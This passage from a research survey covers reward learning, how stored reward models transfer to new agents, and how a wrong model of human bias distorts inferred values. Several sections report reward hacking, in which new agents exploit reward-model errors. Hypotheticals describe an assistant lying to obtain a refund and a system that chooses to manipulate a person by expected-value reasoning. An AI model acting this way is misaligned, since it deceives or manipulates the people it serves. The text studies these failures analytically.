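Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such results to the training algorithms. They begin with a theorem meant to replace the decomposability condition. They argue that a state-only reward transfers if $P-I$ has rank $n-1$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $n$ is the number of states. They then prove that a large random transition matrix almost certainly meets this condition, because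 one singular value of $P-I$ is zero and the others differ from 1 by at most order $n^{-1/4}$.

The condition does not guarantee transfer. The commuter's three states satisfy it, with a rank of 2, but the two rewards still disagree when the buses change. This happens because $P$ averages over the demonstrator's actions, while behaviour reveals values through the differences between actions. The rank condition from the previous section is more reliable because it keeps the actions separate.

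The experiments hold up better than the theorem. They cover five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, one from the healthy ant to the disabled one, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. The method learns the reward with PPO, an algorithm that uses only steps from the agent's current policy, then trains the new agent with SAC, which reuses old steps. In all five transfers, the new agent came close to one trained on the true reward. Transfer was poor when the method used SAC for both stages, so some of the earlier failures probably came from the training and not from the state-only format.

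### Tests since 2025

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, learned a reward in LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad, and then added random wind. Agents trained in the wind on the learned reward mostly landed, with some failures. This evidence is weak because the paper shows the result as drawings of flight paths, without scores or a comparison with another method. In a separate test on a grid of 49 squares, the same algorithm recovered a state-only reward that closely matched the true one.

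Limiting the reward to states is only one way to rule out unwanted rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) lets the reward depend on actions and change over time, but assumes that it combines only a few features. The simulated demonstrator moved around a grid of 25 squares and was rewarded for being at home and for reaching water, with weights that drifted. The researchers learned the reward on an open grid, then used it to plan on two altered grids with added walls or "sticky" squares that hold the agent in place 80% of the time. The scores measure how well each policy predicts the behaviour of someone with the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

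| Policy | Walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Planned from the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned from the few-features reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Planned from a state-only reward that changes over time | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Planned from a fixed state-only reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

In three of four cases, a state-only reward did worse than keeping the old policy. This is only weak evidence against the format, because the true reward also depended only on the state and the time, and the fixed reward could not follow its drift. The test was also built so that the few-features assumption held. The amount of data needed is a bigger concern for modeling a real person. In a related test on the same small grid, the demonstrator's reward changed abruptly five times. The learner needed eight million recorded paths to find all five changes,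 and it found about one from 200,000 paths.

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses a harder kind of transfer, in which both the goal and the dynamics change. The learner sees each goal and each version of the dynamics during training, but never the combination used in the test. The method trains one network to represent what demonstrations with the same dynamics have in common, and another to do the same for demonstrations with the same goal. A state's reward is its similarity, in both representations, to the demonstrator's states at the same stage of the task.

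On four simulated bodies, including an ant and a two-legged walker, new agents reached 93% to 97% of the demonstrator's return, compared with 89% to 92% for the best of three competing methods. In another simulation, a robot feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch. With obstacles in new places, the success rate was 62%, compared with 31% for the best competitor. When only the dynamics changed and the goal stayed the same, an older method with a single shared representation did just as well.

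These results depended on information from the new environment. The learner received 20% of the states from one demonstration of the new pairing. On one of the bodies, a running "half-cheetah", the return fell from 95% with this share to 53% with 10% of the states and 27% with 5%. With none, every method scored between 3% and 6%. The environment also had to label the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task. For a stored model of a person's values, this would mean watching the person, at least briefly, in the new situation before the model was useful there.

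### Values about how a result comes about

Even in simulated running, the reward can depend directly on actions. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual true reward in such tasks includes a penalty for large movements, which a state-only reward cannot express. This may partly explain why, when Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on the half-cheetah in an unchanged environment, it scored 1,839.8 with a reward over states and actions but only 891.9 with a state-only reward.

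Qureshi and colleagues keep actions in the reward and instead fix the shaping by setting each state's potential to the agent's "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent can influence what happens next. Like the anchor in Hao and colleagues' method, this is an assumption that cannot be tested by observing behaviour. If the states that give a person the most influence are not the ones they value most, the mismatch introduces an error into the learned reward.

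Many human values concern how a result comes about. Suppose an assistant can get a person a refund by giving the shop the true reason or by inventing a more persuasive one. If the state records only the person's account balance, a state-only reward treats both methods equally, and the assistant will use whichever is quicker or more likely to work. Similarly, if the state leaves out past promises, an evening at home earns the same reward whether or not the person had promised to spend it helping a friend move house.

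The standard reply is to include history in the state, just as recording yesterday's choice captured a preference for alternating between the stairs and the lift. The state could then record that the refund came from a lie, or that a promise is still outstanding. For deception, it would have to record how a false belief arose as well as the belief itself, because someone may not mind that a neighbour overestimates their salary but still be unwilling to lie about it.

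But recording history brings back the ambiguity that the state-only format was meant to remove. "At the office, having taken the stairs" and "at the office, having taken the lift" are now two states, so they can have different rewards, and the shaped reward with its 5 and 10 is possible again. If the state records everything that has happened, each state has only one possible predecessor. No chain of links can then connect the states that follow one situation with those that follow another, so the decomposability condition fails.

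Adding twenty yes-or-no facts about the past to the state also multiplies the number of states by about a million, and most of those states will never appear in the data.

A shorter record avoids the worst of this. If the state includes only whether a promise is outstanding, many different histories lead to the same state, and the links can survive. But someone has to decide in advance which facts about the past matter to this person, and the receiving system has to keep the same record. If an assistant starts work on Friday with only the person's calendar and bank balance, it has no record of what they promised a friend on Tuesday, so the number stored for breaking a promise will not affect its plans for the weekend.

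## When the assumed link between values and choices is wrong

The guarantees so far have assumed that the source system knows how the person's values lead to choices. A learned reward depends on the system's model of that link, called the behavioural model. A system that assumes a different behavioural model will infer a different reward from the same choices.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that knows people underestimate how long their work takes will infer that the student wanted to finish on time, but one that attributes the student's behavior to impatience may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. They warn that the second system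 might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Transferring only the reward separates it from the model of how the person makes choices. Suppose one system has correctly inferred that a student cares a lot about deadlines but plans poorly. It transfers only the reward to a second system, which assumes that people plan accurately. The second system won't suggest starting the next paper earlier. When the student misses that deadline too, it will infer that the student cares less about deadlines than the transferred reward indicated.

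### Opposite values, same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function paired with a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits a person if its planner, given its reward function, returns the policy the person follows.

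Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy.

Suppose three people use a building with a fast lift, stairs that take two minutes and an escalator that takes five. The hurried person gives arriving a value of 10 and picks the option with the highest return. The anti-rational person gives arriving a value of −10 and always picks the option with the lowest return. The creature of habit values nothing and takes the quickest route.

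| Person | Fast lift | Stairs | Escalator | What they take | What a system maximising their reward picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 10 | 9 | 6.6 | Lift | Lift |
| Anti-rational | −10 | −9 | −6.6 | Lift | Escalator |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lift | Anything |

These three also behave identically in every other building, because reversing both the reward and the choice rule leaves the choice unchanged. Watching a person in several environments therefore does not help here, although it removed much of the ambiguity when the behavioural model was known. If the person is in a hurry and the system stored the anti-rational person's reward, it will send them to the escalator, which is the worst option.

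A receiving system can only partly protect itself by choosing cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some reward it can't rule out. With two options, each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Flipping a coin keeps the expected regret to 1 at most, and no other rule guarantees a lower limit.

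### Why simplicity does not settle it

Nobody believes in the anti-rational person, and the obvious reason is that the hurried person is a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity cannot do this work. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Running a planner on a reward takes very little code. Any pair that fits therefore contains a description of the person's policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
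2. The creature of habit consists of the policy plus a few lines that ignore the reward. That pair is therefore close to the minimum.
3. Reversing the sign of both halves of a pair also takes very little code, so a person's true reward and its negative are about equally simple.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the minimum, so a preference for simplicity works against it.

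The fourth step is a conjecture, and the case for it is informal. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price is bias. People also disagree about what counts as bias. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a reasonable pair includes judgements that the behaviour does not contain.

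A good objection to this step is that if a brain contains something like a planner and a reward, the shortest description of the person's behaviour may already consist of those two parts. The creature of habit would then be slightly *more* complex than the true pair, because it would need the same description plus the lines that ignore the reward. An argument like Armstrong and Mindermann's would also seem to imply that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which is hard to accept.

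The objection weakens the fourth step but leaves the third intact. Even if the true pair is the simplest, its description is shorter than its negative's by only two minus signs. A programming language with minimising as its basic operation could make the negative shorter instead. It would be unwise to let the choice of language determine whether we infer what a person wants or the exact opposite.

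Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be derived from observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are irrational.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

Researchers usually assume one of the three standard behavioural models. These are at least closer to the truth than the anti-rational planner, so the practical question is how much damage a moderately wrong model does. Skalse and Abate answer this for a learner with unlimited data. In their setup, the person follows one model and the learner assumes another. The learner then picks a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the model it assumes. The error is tolerable if every reward the learner could pick this way passes the chosen test.

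| Model the learner assumes | Errors tolerated for the best policies | Errors tolerated for the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ only |

Under the optimality model, a learner that sees the person take the slow lift even once must treat the lift as one of that person's best options.

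The Boltzmann model can be much less accurate and still identify the best policy than it can be when the learner needs to rank every option. Suppose a person with the reward (3, 2, 0) for A, B and C picks A 70% of the time, but picks B only 10% of the time and C 20%, because B sits on a low shelf. The learner correctly finds that A is best, but it ranks C above B and will recommend C when A runs out. It gets the whole ranking right only if the person's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, with the same $\beta$ in every state.

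Confusing the maximum-entropy model with the Boltzmann model can even lead a learner to the wrong best policy. Suppose a person chooses between a restaurant with a set meal worth 2 to them and one with ten dishes worth 1 each, and eats one step after choosing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the set meal is worth 1.8 and each of the ten dishes is worth 0.9. If the person follows the maximum-entropy model with $\alpha=1$, they get a bonus for keeping their choices spread out, which raises the value of the second restaurant to $0.9\,(1+\ln 10)\approx 2.97$. They choose the second restaurant 76% of the time, so a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will conclude that they prefer the food there.

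Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models is robust to errors in the dynamics or the discount factor, and both errors are easy to make about a person. The result applies to any model that shaping or redistribution leaves unchanged, so a more realistic model would probably have the same weakness.

A person's choices depend on the dynamics they believe in. Suppose the slow lift has become fast and the person in a hurry hasn't noticed. They still take the stairs 85% of the time, as the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ predicts for someone who thinks the lift takes four minutes. Now suppose a system models the lift as fast and assumes the person does too. If it is also given that arriving is worth 10 and that the person is neutral about lifts, it will infer that they enjoy the stairs, with a reward of about 1.4 per minute. In the tower with the forty-minute climb and the two-minute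 lift, a receiving system with this reward will send them up the stairs.

Impatience can look like dislike in the same way. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.3 is neutral about the course and values the later job at 3. The course and later job together are then worth 0.9 to them, slightly less than the immediate job's 1. A system that is given the later job's value but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer a reward of −1.8 for the course. An adviser that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 should recommend the course, which is worth 2.7 by the person's true rewards, but with the inferred reward it will recommend the immediate job.

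Many people's choices don't fit any single discount factor. Shah and colleagues note that people usually prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, some take the \$100 immediately instead of waiting a day for \$110. Someone with a fixed daily discount factor would make the same choice both times, waiting for the \$110 if the factor is above 0.91 and taking the \$100 if it is lower. All three standard models assume a fixed factor, so a system that uses one of them must attribute the reversal to noise or to a change in values.

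In the worst case, even a very small error in the assumed link can make the learned values badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that however slightly the assumed dynamics or discount factor is wrong, the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one can be 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it, which they call very large. They also prove that tiny unexplained changes in behaviour can reverse the ranking the learner infers. A person who prefers the stairs by 0.002 takes them 50.05% of the time under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$. If some quirk lowers that to 49.95%, the learner infers the opposite preference.

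As they point out, this proof relies on rewards that are very close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have. The person in the example loses only 0.002 by making the mistake.

### Experiments with simulated biases

The theorems cover every possible reward, so they don't show how badly a typical inference goes wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this with simulated people. They took the equation a rational agent uses to compute each state's value and changed one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produced optimists, pessimists and people who overestimate their control over events. Changing the rewards produced people who weigh losses more heavily than gains, and changing the discounting produced several kinds of short-sightedness.

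The learner began with a list of possible rewards, all equally likely, and updated their probabilities as it observed the person's choices. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had one of the other biases, its estimate of the reward was often worse than if it had observed nothing, because a wrong model of the person can make the learner confident in a wrong reward. In one test, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further away. The learner inferred that the larger reward could not be worth much more to them.

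A roughly correct model of the bias avoided much of the damage. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption. A learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did better than one that assumed no short-sightedness. These results are more encouraging than the theorem about discount factors because Chan and colleagues averaged over a short list of simple rewards, while the theorem allows the most misleading reward that fits.

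When the learner knew the bias exactly, it could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward was, so watching them revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, and otherwise went off the road to overtake. Watching that driver gave about as much information as narrowing the four rewards down to two. But in tests on small random environments, many strengths of bias, especially extreme ones, made a person's behaviour less informative than a rational person's, even to a learner with the right model. Loss-averse behaviour was never more informative than rational behaviour.

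### Options the person never considered

A choice is evidence about a person's values only relative to the options the person considered, and a system may be wrong about what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice, though a cheaper, larger packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

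The worst errors occur when a person picks the best of a bad set of options and the system assumes they were choosing from a good set. Suppose four options are worth 3, 2, 0 and −1 to a person who notices only the last two, and so takes the one worth 0. If the system assumes they chose from the first three, it infers that they prefer the option worth 0 to those worth 3 and 2, which is the reverse of what they value. If it assumes they chose from all four, it makes the same error but also learns, correctly, that they prefer 0 to −1.

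Freedman and colleagues tested this by simulating people who crossed grids containing lava. For each type of error, they ran 24 trials and measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew the true options. The median loss was zero for every type, so most of these mistakes did not matter. The average loss was also close to zero when both the person and the robot had considered the best route. But when the person had missed the best route and the robot was unaware of some routes the person had considered, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot knew all the routes the person had considered but added others, the average was 0.23.

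They therefore suggest that a system should assume too many options rather than too few. This would not have helped with the peanuts, where the shopper noticed only one packet and so made no comparison. A receiving system can't correct such mistakes, because a stored reward contains no record of the options the person saw.

### Learning the biases from data

If assuming a model of how people's values lead to their choices is dangerous, a system could try to learn that model (the planner) along with the values (the reward). Shah and colleagues tested this on random mazes, using simulated people with biases such as impatience, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence, each with and without random noise. They used a neural network that can imitate many planners, and assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes.

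One version of the method learned the planner from 7,000 mazes where it was given the person's reward, then used that planner to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version was given no rewards and started with a rational planner, which it then adjusted. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned when it planned using the rewards each version inferred.

| Assumption about the planner | All simulated people | Rational person | Person with random noise only |
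|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be rational, then fixed | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational, then fixed | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact rational planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

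Learning the planner worked better than assuming a wrong one. Shah and colleagues still judged the results to be mixed, because the network only approximates a planner, and they concluded that the loss from approximation outweighs the gain from learning. When the person was rational, the exact planner scored 98.1% and no network reached 90%. But their own averages seem to favor learning more than their conclusion does, since the exact planner's score fell sharply once people made random errors.

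The version with no starting assumption shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It recovered almost no value, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the rational person's actions, compared with 62.0% for the version that had learned from known rewards. A receiving system therefore can't check a stored reward by seeing whether it predicts what the person does, even in a new environment, because errors in the planner and the reward can cancel out.

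### Supplying the missing assumptions

Both successful versions of Shah and colleagues' method rely on a normative assumption, either that people are close to rational or that the system knows what they want in some tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) builds on the second assumption. It uses tasks with known rewards to train a model that infers rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. For a real person, such tasks might be games played for points. The method would then depend on the person having the same biases in the game as in the rest of their life, but Shah and colleagues think people's biases probably differ between tasks.

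Another reply is to collect richer evidence than ordinary behaviour provides. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that intervening can separate explanations that observation leaves open. It adapts techniques for tampering with rewards to diagnose hidden biases in how people use feedback. In the lift example, telling the person that the lift is now fast would show whether they had been taking the stairs by mistake. Asking them would also help, but answers are behaviour too, and the anti-rational person would give the same answers as the hurried one. Questions and interventions can narrow down the plausible planners only if the system first assumes that people mostly say what they mean.

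Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person makes a choice. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. These two possible rewards are exact opposites, but both fit her call. Seeing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would show which reward she has, provided an observer could tell which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents his manner.

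Getting the planner right matters even more when a system can influence the person. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, the system may infer either that they wanted it or that the advert overrode their judgement. Suppose it assigns only a 1% probability to the first explanation. Leaving the person alone is worth 10. Manipulating them is worth 9 by their original values, but 200 if the new desire counts as their own. The expected value of manipulation is then 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.9, which is more than 10, so the system manipulates them.

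A more optimistic reply is that behavioural models can be imperfect, as long as improving them improves the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) confirm that small, deliberately constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they also prove that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so halving the model's error halves the bound. They tested their analysis on human data as well as simulations, which is rare in this field.

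Work since 2025 has made the models more detailed, but there is still little evidence from real people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovered what drivers tend to overlook in real road scenes, but the drivers were simulated and the method was given their rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for adjusting the assumed rationality $\beta$ for each response when training chatbots on human judgements. Earlier methods lower $\beta$ for any question likely to trigger a bias, which also gives less weight to answers from people who avoided the bias.

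Adding biases to a model does not necessarily make it more accurate. Psychologists often fit people's choices with a model that learns at different speeds from good and bad news, and report that people give too much weight to good news and to news that confirms their earlier choice. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted this model to a simulated agent that learned by Bayes' rule and had no bias, and found the same two biases. A source system that used the model could therefore correct for errors the person never made, and pass a distorted reward to the new system.

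Experiments on people can't easily expose such a mistake. If Chan and colleagues had asked real people for their reward functions instead of simulating them, they would have needed a theory of how biases affect people's answers, and an error in that theory could have made an incorrect reward function look correct.

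## Training a new agent on a stored reward model

A stored reward model can fail when a different agent trains on it, even in the same environment and even if the source system asked good questions and assumed the right behavioural model. A reward model tends to be accurate for the behaviour its first agent produced, and a new agent may behave differently.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained an agent and a reward model together on nine video games. The agent never received the game's score as a reward. After a start from human demonstrations, their system repeated four steps:

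1. The agent plays.
2. An annotator compares pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. A neural network, the reward model, fits the annotator's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The agent trains on the network's scores.

This loop can correct the network's mistakes. If the agent discovers a pointless trick that the network scores highly, clips of the trick soon reach the annotator, and the network learns to score it lower. The corrections end once the network is stored and clips stop going to the annotator. A new agent trained on the stored network starts by acting at random, which the first agent stopped doing long ago, and it may later find tricks that the first agent never tried.

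In principle, comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible step, given unlimited data about all of them. But an agent supplies data only about the steps it takes.

### Retraining from scratch

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied how stored reward models perform when training new agents in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model together with a first agent, using answers simulated from a known true reward. Then they froze the reward model, trained a new agent on it from random starting weights, and scored both agents by the true reward.

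Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner also used to test AIRL. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons. The researchers varied how long the first agent trained, up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

The longer the first agent trained, the better it ran and the worse the new agents ran. The new agents had the same body, learning algorithm and environment as the first. They differed only in their random starting weights and in training on a finished reward model instead of one that was still developing.

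McKinney and colleagues examined the comparisons to find the cause. When the first agent trained for 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor running to good. When it trained for 8 million, nearly all of them showed good running. They hypothesise that a reward model from the longer run can tell fast running from slightly faster running but gives poor guidance to an agent that is still flailing on the ground. They did not test this separately. If they are right, judging a reward model by how well its own agent performs, which is the obvious method, can favour the models that are least useful for training other agents.

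The reversal did not appear in a grid of 100 squares, where new agents did slightly better than the first ones and further training of the first agent did not clearly harm them. However, the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one started to grow after 400,000 steps, so the learned reward was getting worse without yet affecting behaviour.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a small test of the same kind in 2018, freezing learned rewards for Atari games and training new agents on them. McKinney and colleagues cite the failures in that test as a sign that the problem extends to harder tasks, but caution that the cause may be different.

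### False peaks, and what averaging does about them

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues isolates another way a stored reward model can fail. A wall with a narrow gap divides a grid of 400 squares into an inside room and an outside room, and the true reward favours staying inside. The first agent mostly stays there, so few comparisons cover the outside room, and the reward model's scores for that room are close to arbitrary.

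In this test the researchers calculated the new agent's policy directly from the learned reward, so poor guidance during training could not explain any failures. When the reward model was a single network, some of the new agents did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The agents that did worse had pursued squares that the network scored highly by accident. When the researchers used the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agents scored about the same with one network or five, so nobody could have detected the problem with the single network by watching them.

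A made-up example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the outside room has 200 squares and the network's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of these 200 errors is typically about 2.7. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the largest error to about 1.2. If the best inside square's true score is 2 points above those of the outside squares, an agent using one network leaves the room, while an agent using the average stays.

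Averaging removes only the errors on which the networks differ. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found an error that five networks could easily share. They trained a network on an expert's moves in a small grid, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and covers the square on arrival. The network's scores closely matched the true reward on those moves, but when the researchers removed the goal from the image, the network still gave a score close to 1. It had learned to reward the absence of a visible goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that an agent with this reward would be drawn to any object that made the goals disappear.

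### How long the new agent trains

Retraining sometimes works well. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a handwritten reward function and learn only a correction to it, using comparisons between the current agent's behaviour and that of a separate reference policy. They then repeated McKinney and colleagues' test with the repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar management and pandemic policy. New agents came close to the best possible performance in all three, although the test covered only three random seeds.

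Broader coverage of states may explain part of this. A handwritten reward already gives a sensible score to states that no agent has visited, and the reference policy adds comparisons from states the trained agent avoids. In a separate test, a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a competent one, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the range of states a reference policy visits matters more than its skill.

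They also trained the new agents for much longer than the agents used during the repair. This improved results in the pandemic simulation but worsened them in blood-sugar management. They advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as the original.

That advice is awkward to apply to a stored model of someone's values, because it means the model is safe only up to a certain amount of optimisation. The source system would have to record that limit and pass it on with the model. A limit measured in training steps is meaningful only if the receiving system uses a similar learning algorithm, since a more capable agent may find in a thousand steps what the first agent would not have found in a million.

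### When success and failure rise together

Many developers now train their own agents on reward models that others have already trained. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested this with robots in *CriticHack* (2026). They used an existing reward model, Robometer, to score images of a robot arm that was supposed to open the middle drawer. Before training on these scores, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong one in 14.1%, and mostly achieved nothing in the rest.

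Training the policy on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training the same policy on the simulator's true record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer and to 10.0% with the true record.

Robometer could barely distinguish the untrained policy's successes from failures that involved the wrong drawer. Given one of each, it scored the success higher 54% of the time, little better than chance. A developer who checked Robometer beforehand on random pairs of successes and failures would have seen little cause for concern, because it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Only about a sixth of the failures involved the wrong drawer, so they had little effect on the overall score.

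Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Developers often penalise the new policy for drifting from the old one, and the best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of outcome $y$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.6, other failures score 0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. Starting from 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, the formula gives 30%, 25% and 45%. Both of the high-scoring outcomes grow at the expense of the low-scoring one. Wrong-drawer failures do not need to score higher than successes for this to happen. They only need to score higher than whatever they replace.

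This rule uses only the untrained policy's behaviour, so the researchers could make predictions before training. In a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and in neither of the others.

They also reduced the problem by scoring each attempt on altered images, in which every object the instruction did not mention was back in its starting place. Opening the wrong drawer therefore earned nothing. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, and success rose as much as with the true record. This fix requires knowing which objects to ignore. An instruction about a drawer makes that clear, but a stored model of a person's values does not include a list of what the person does not care about.

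### Language models from different starting points

Chatbot developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers to a question and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model itself, called the policy, usually with an algorithm such as PPO. The reward model is normally also a language model, modified to output a number instead of text, so both it and the policy are trained from a starting model.

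Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, measured how well reward models' scores on a test predict their usefulness in each application. The test has 1,865 questions, most with one good answer and three bad ones. For the first application, choosing among candidate answers, the researchers had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question in seven other sets of tasks, and 113 reward models chose among them. The reward models' test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their success at choosing.

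For the second use, they trained the same language model with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. The last two columns of the table cover different tasks, so their levels can't be compared.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu line, trained on matching questions | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
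| Two from the Tulu line, trained on other questions | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three made deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest test scores and were the best at choosing among existing answers. But training a policy on them improved it by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the first group. One of the deliberately poor models, with a test score of 42, improved the policy as much as the best of them.

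Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B descend from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not try less closely related pairs with PPO, because it is complicated to combine a policy and a reward model that divide text into different units. The evidence is also thin because it comes from only three reward models, all with the same starting model, and one policy. A weaker drift penalty did not close the gap.

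They advise reusing the recipe of a good reward model rather than the finished model, which they call the checkpoint. A developer should collect the same training data, apply the same settings, and build a new reward model on the policy's own starting model. For a person's values, this would mean transferring the person's recorded answers. Hao and colleagues' analysis of inverse reinforcement learning suggested the same approach, since their more reliable method also needed the original observations.

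### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theory that may account for part of this pattern. They distinguish two properties. Accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that a reward model puts in the right order. Reward variance is how much its scores differ among the answers that a particular policy is likely to write:

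$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the gaps between them and on the policy.

Suppose a person prefers brief answers and, among long answers, prefers those with examples. A stored reward model ranks every pair correctly, scoring brief answers at 1, long answers with examples at 0.02 and long answers without examples at 0. One policy writes brief answers half the time and long answers without examples the other half, so the variance of its rewards is 0.25. A second policy almost always writes long answers, half of them with examples. The variance of its rewards is only about 0.0001, so it gets hardly any signal about which of its answers are better.

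Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

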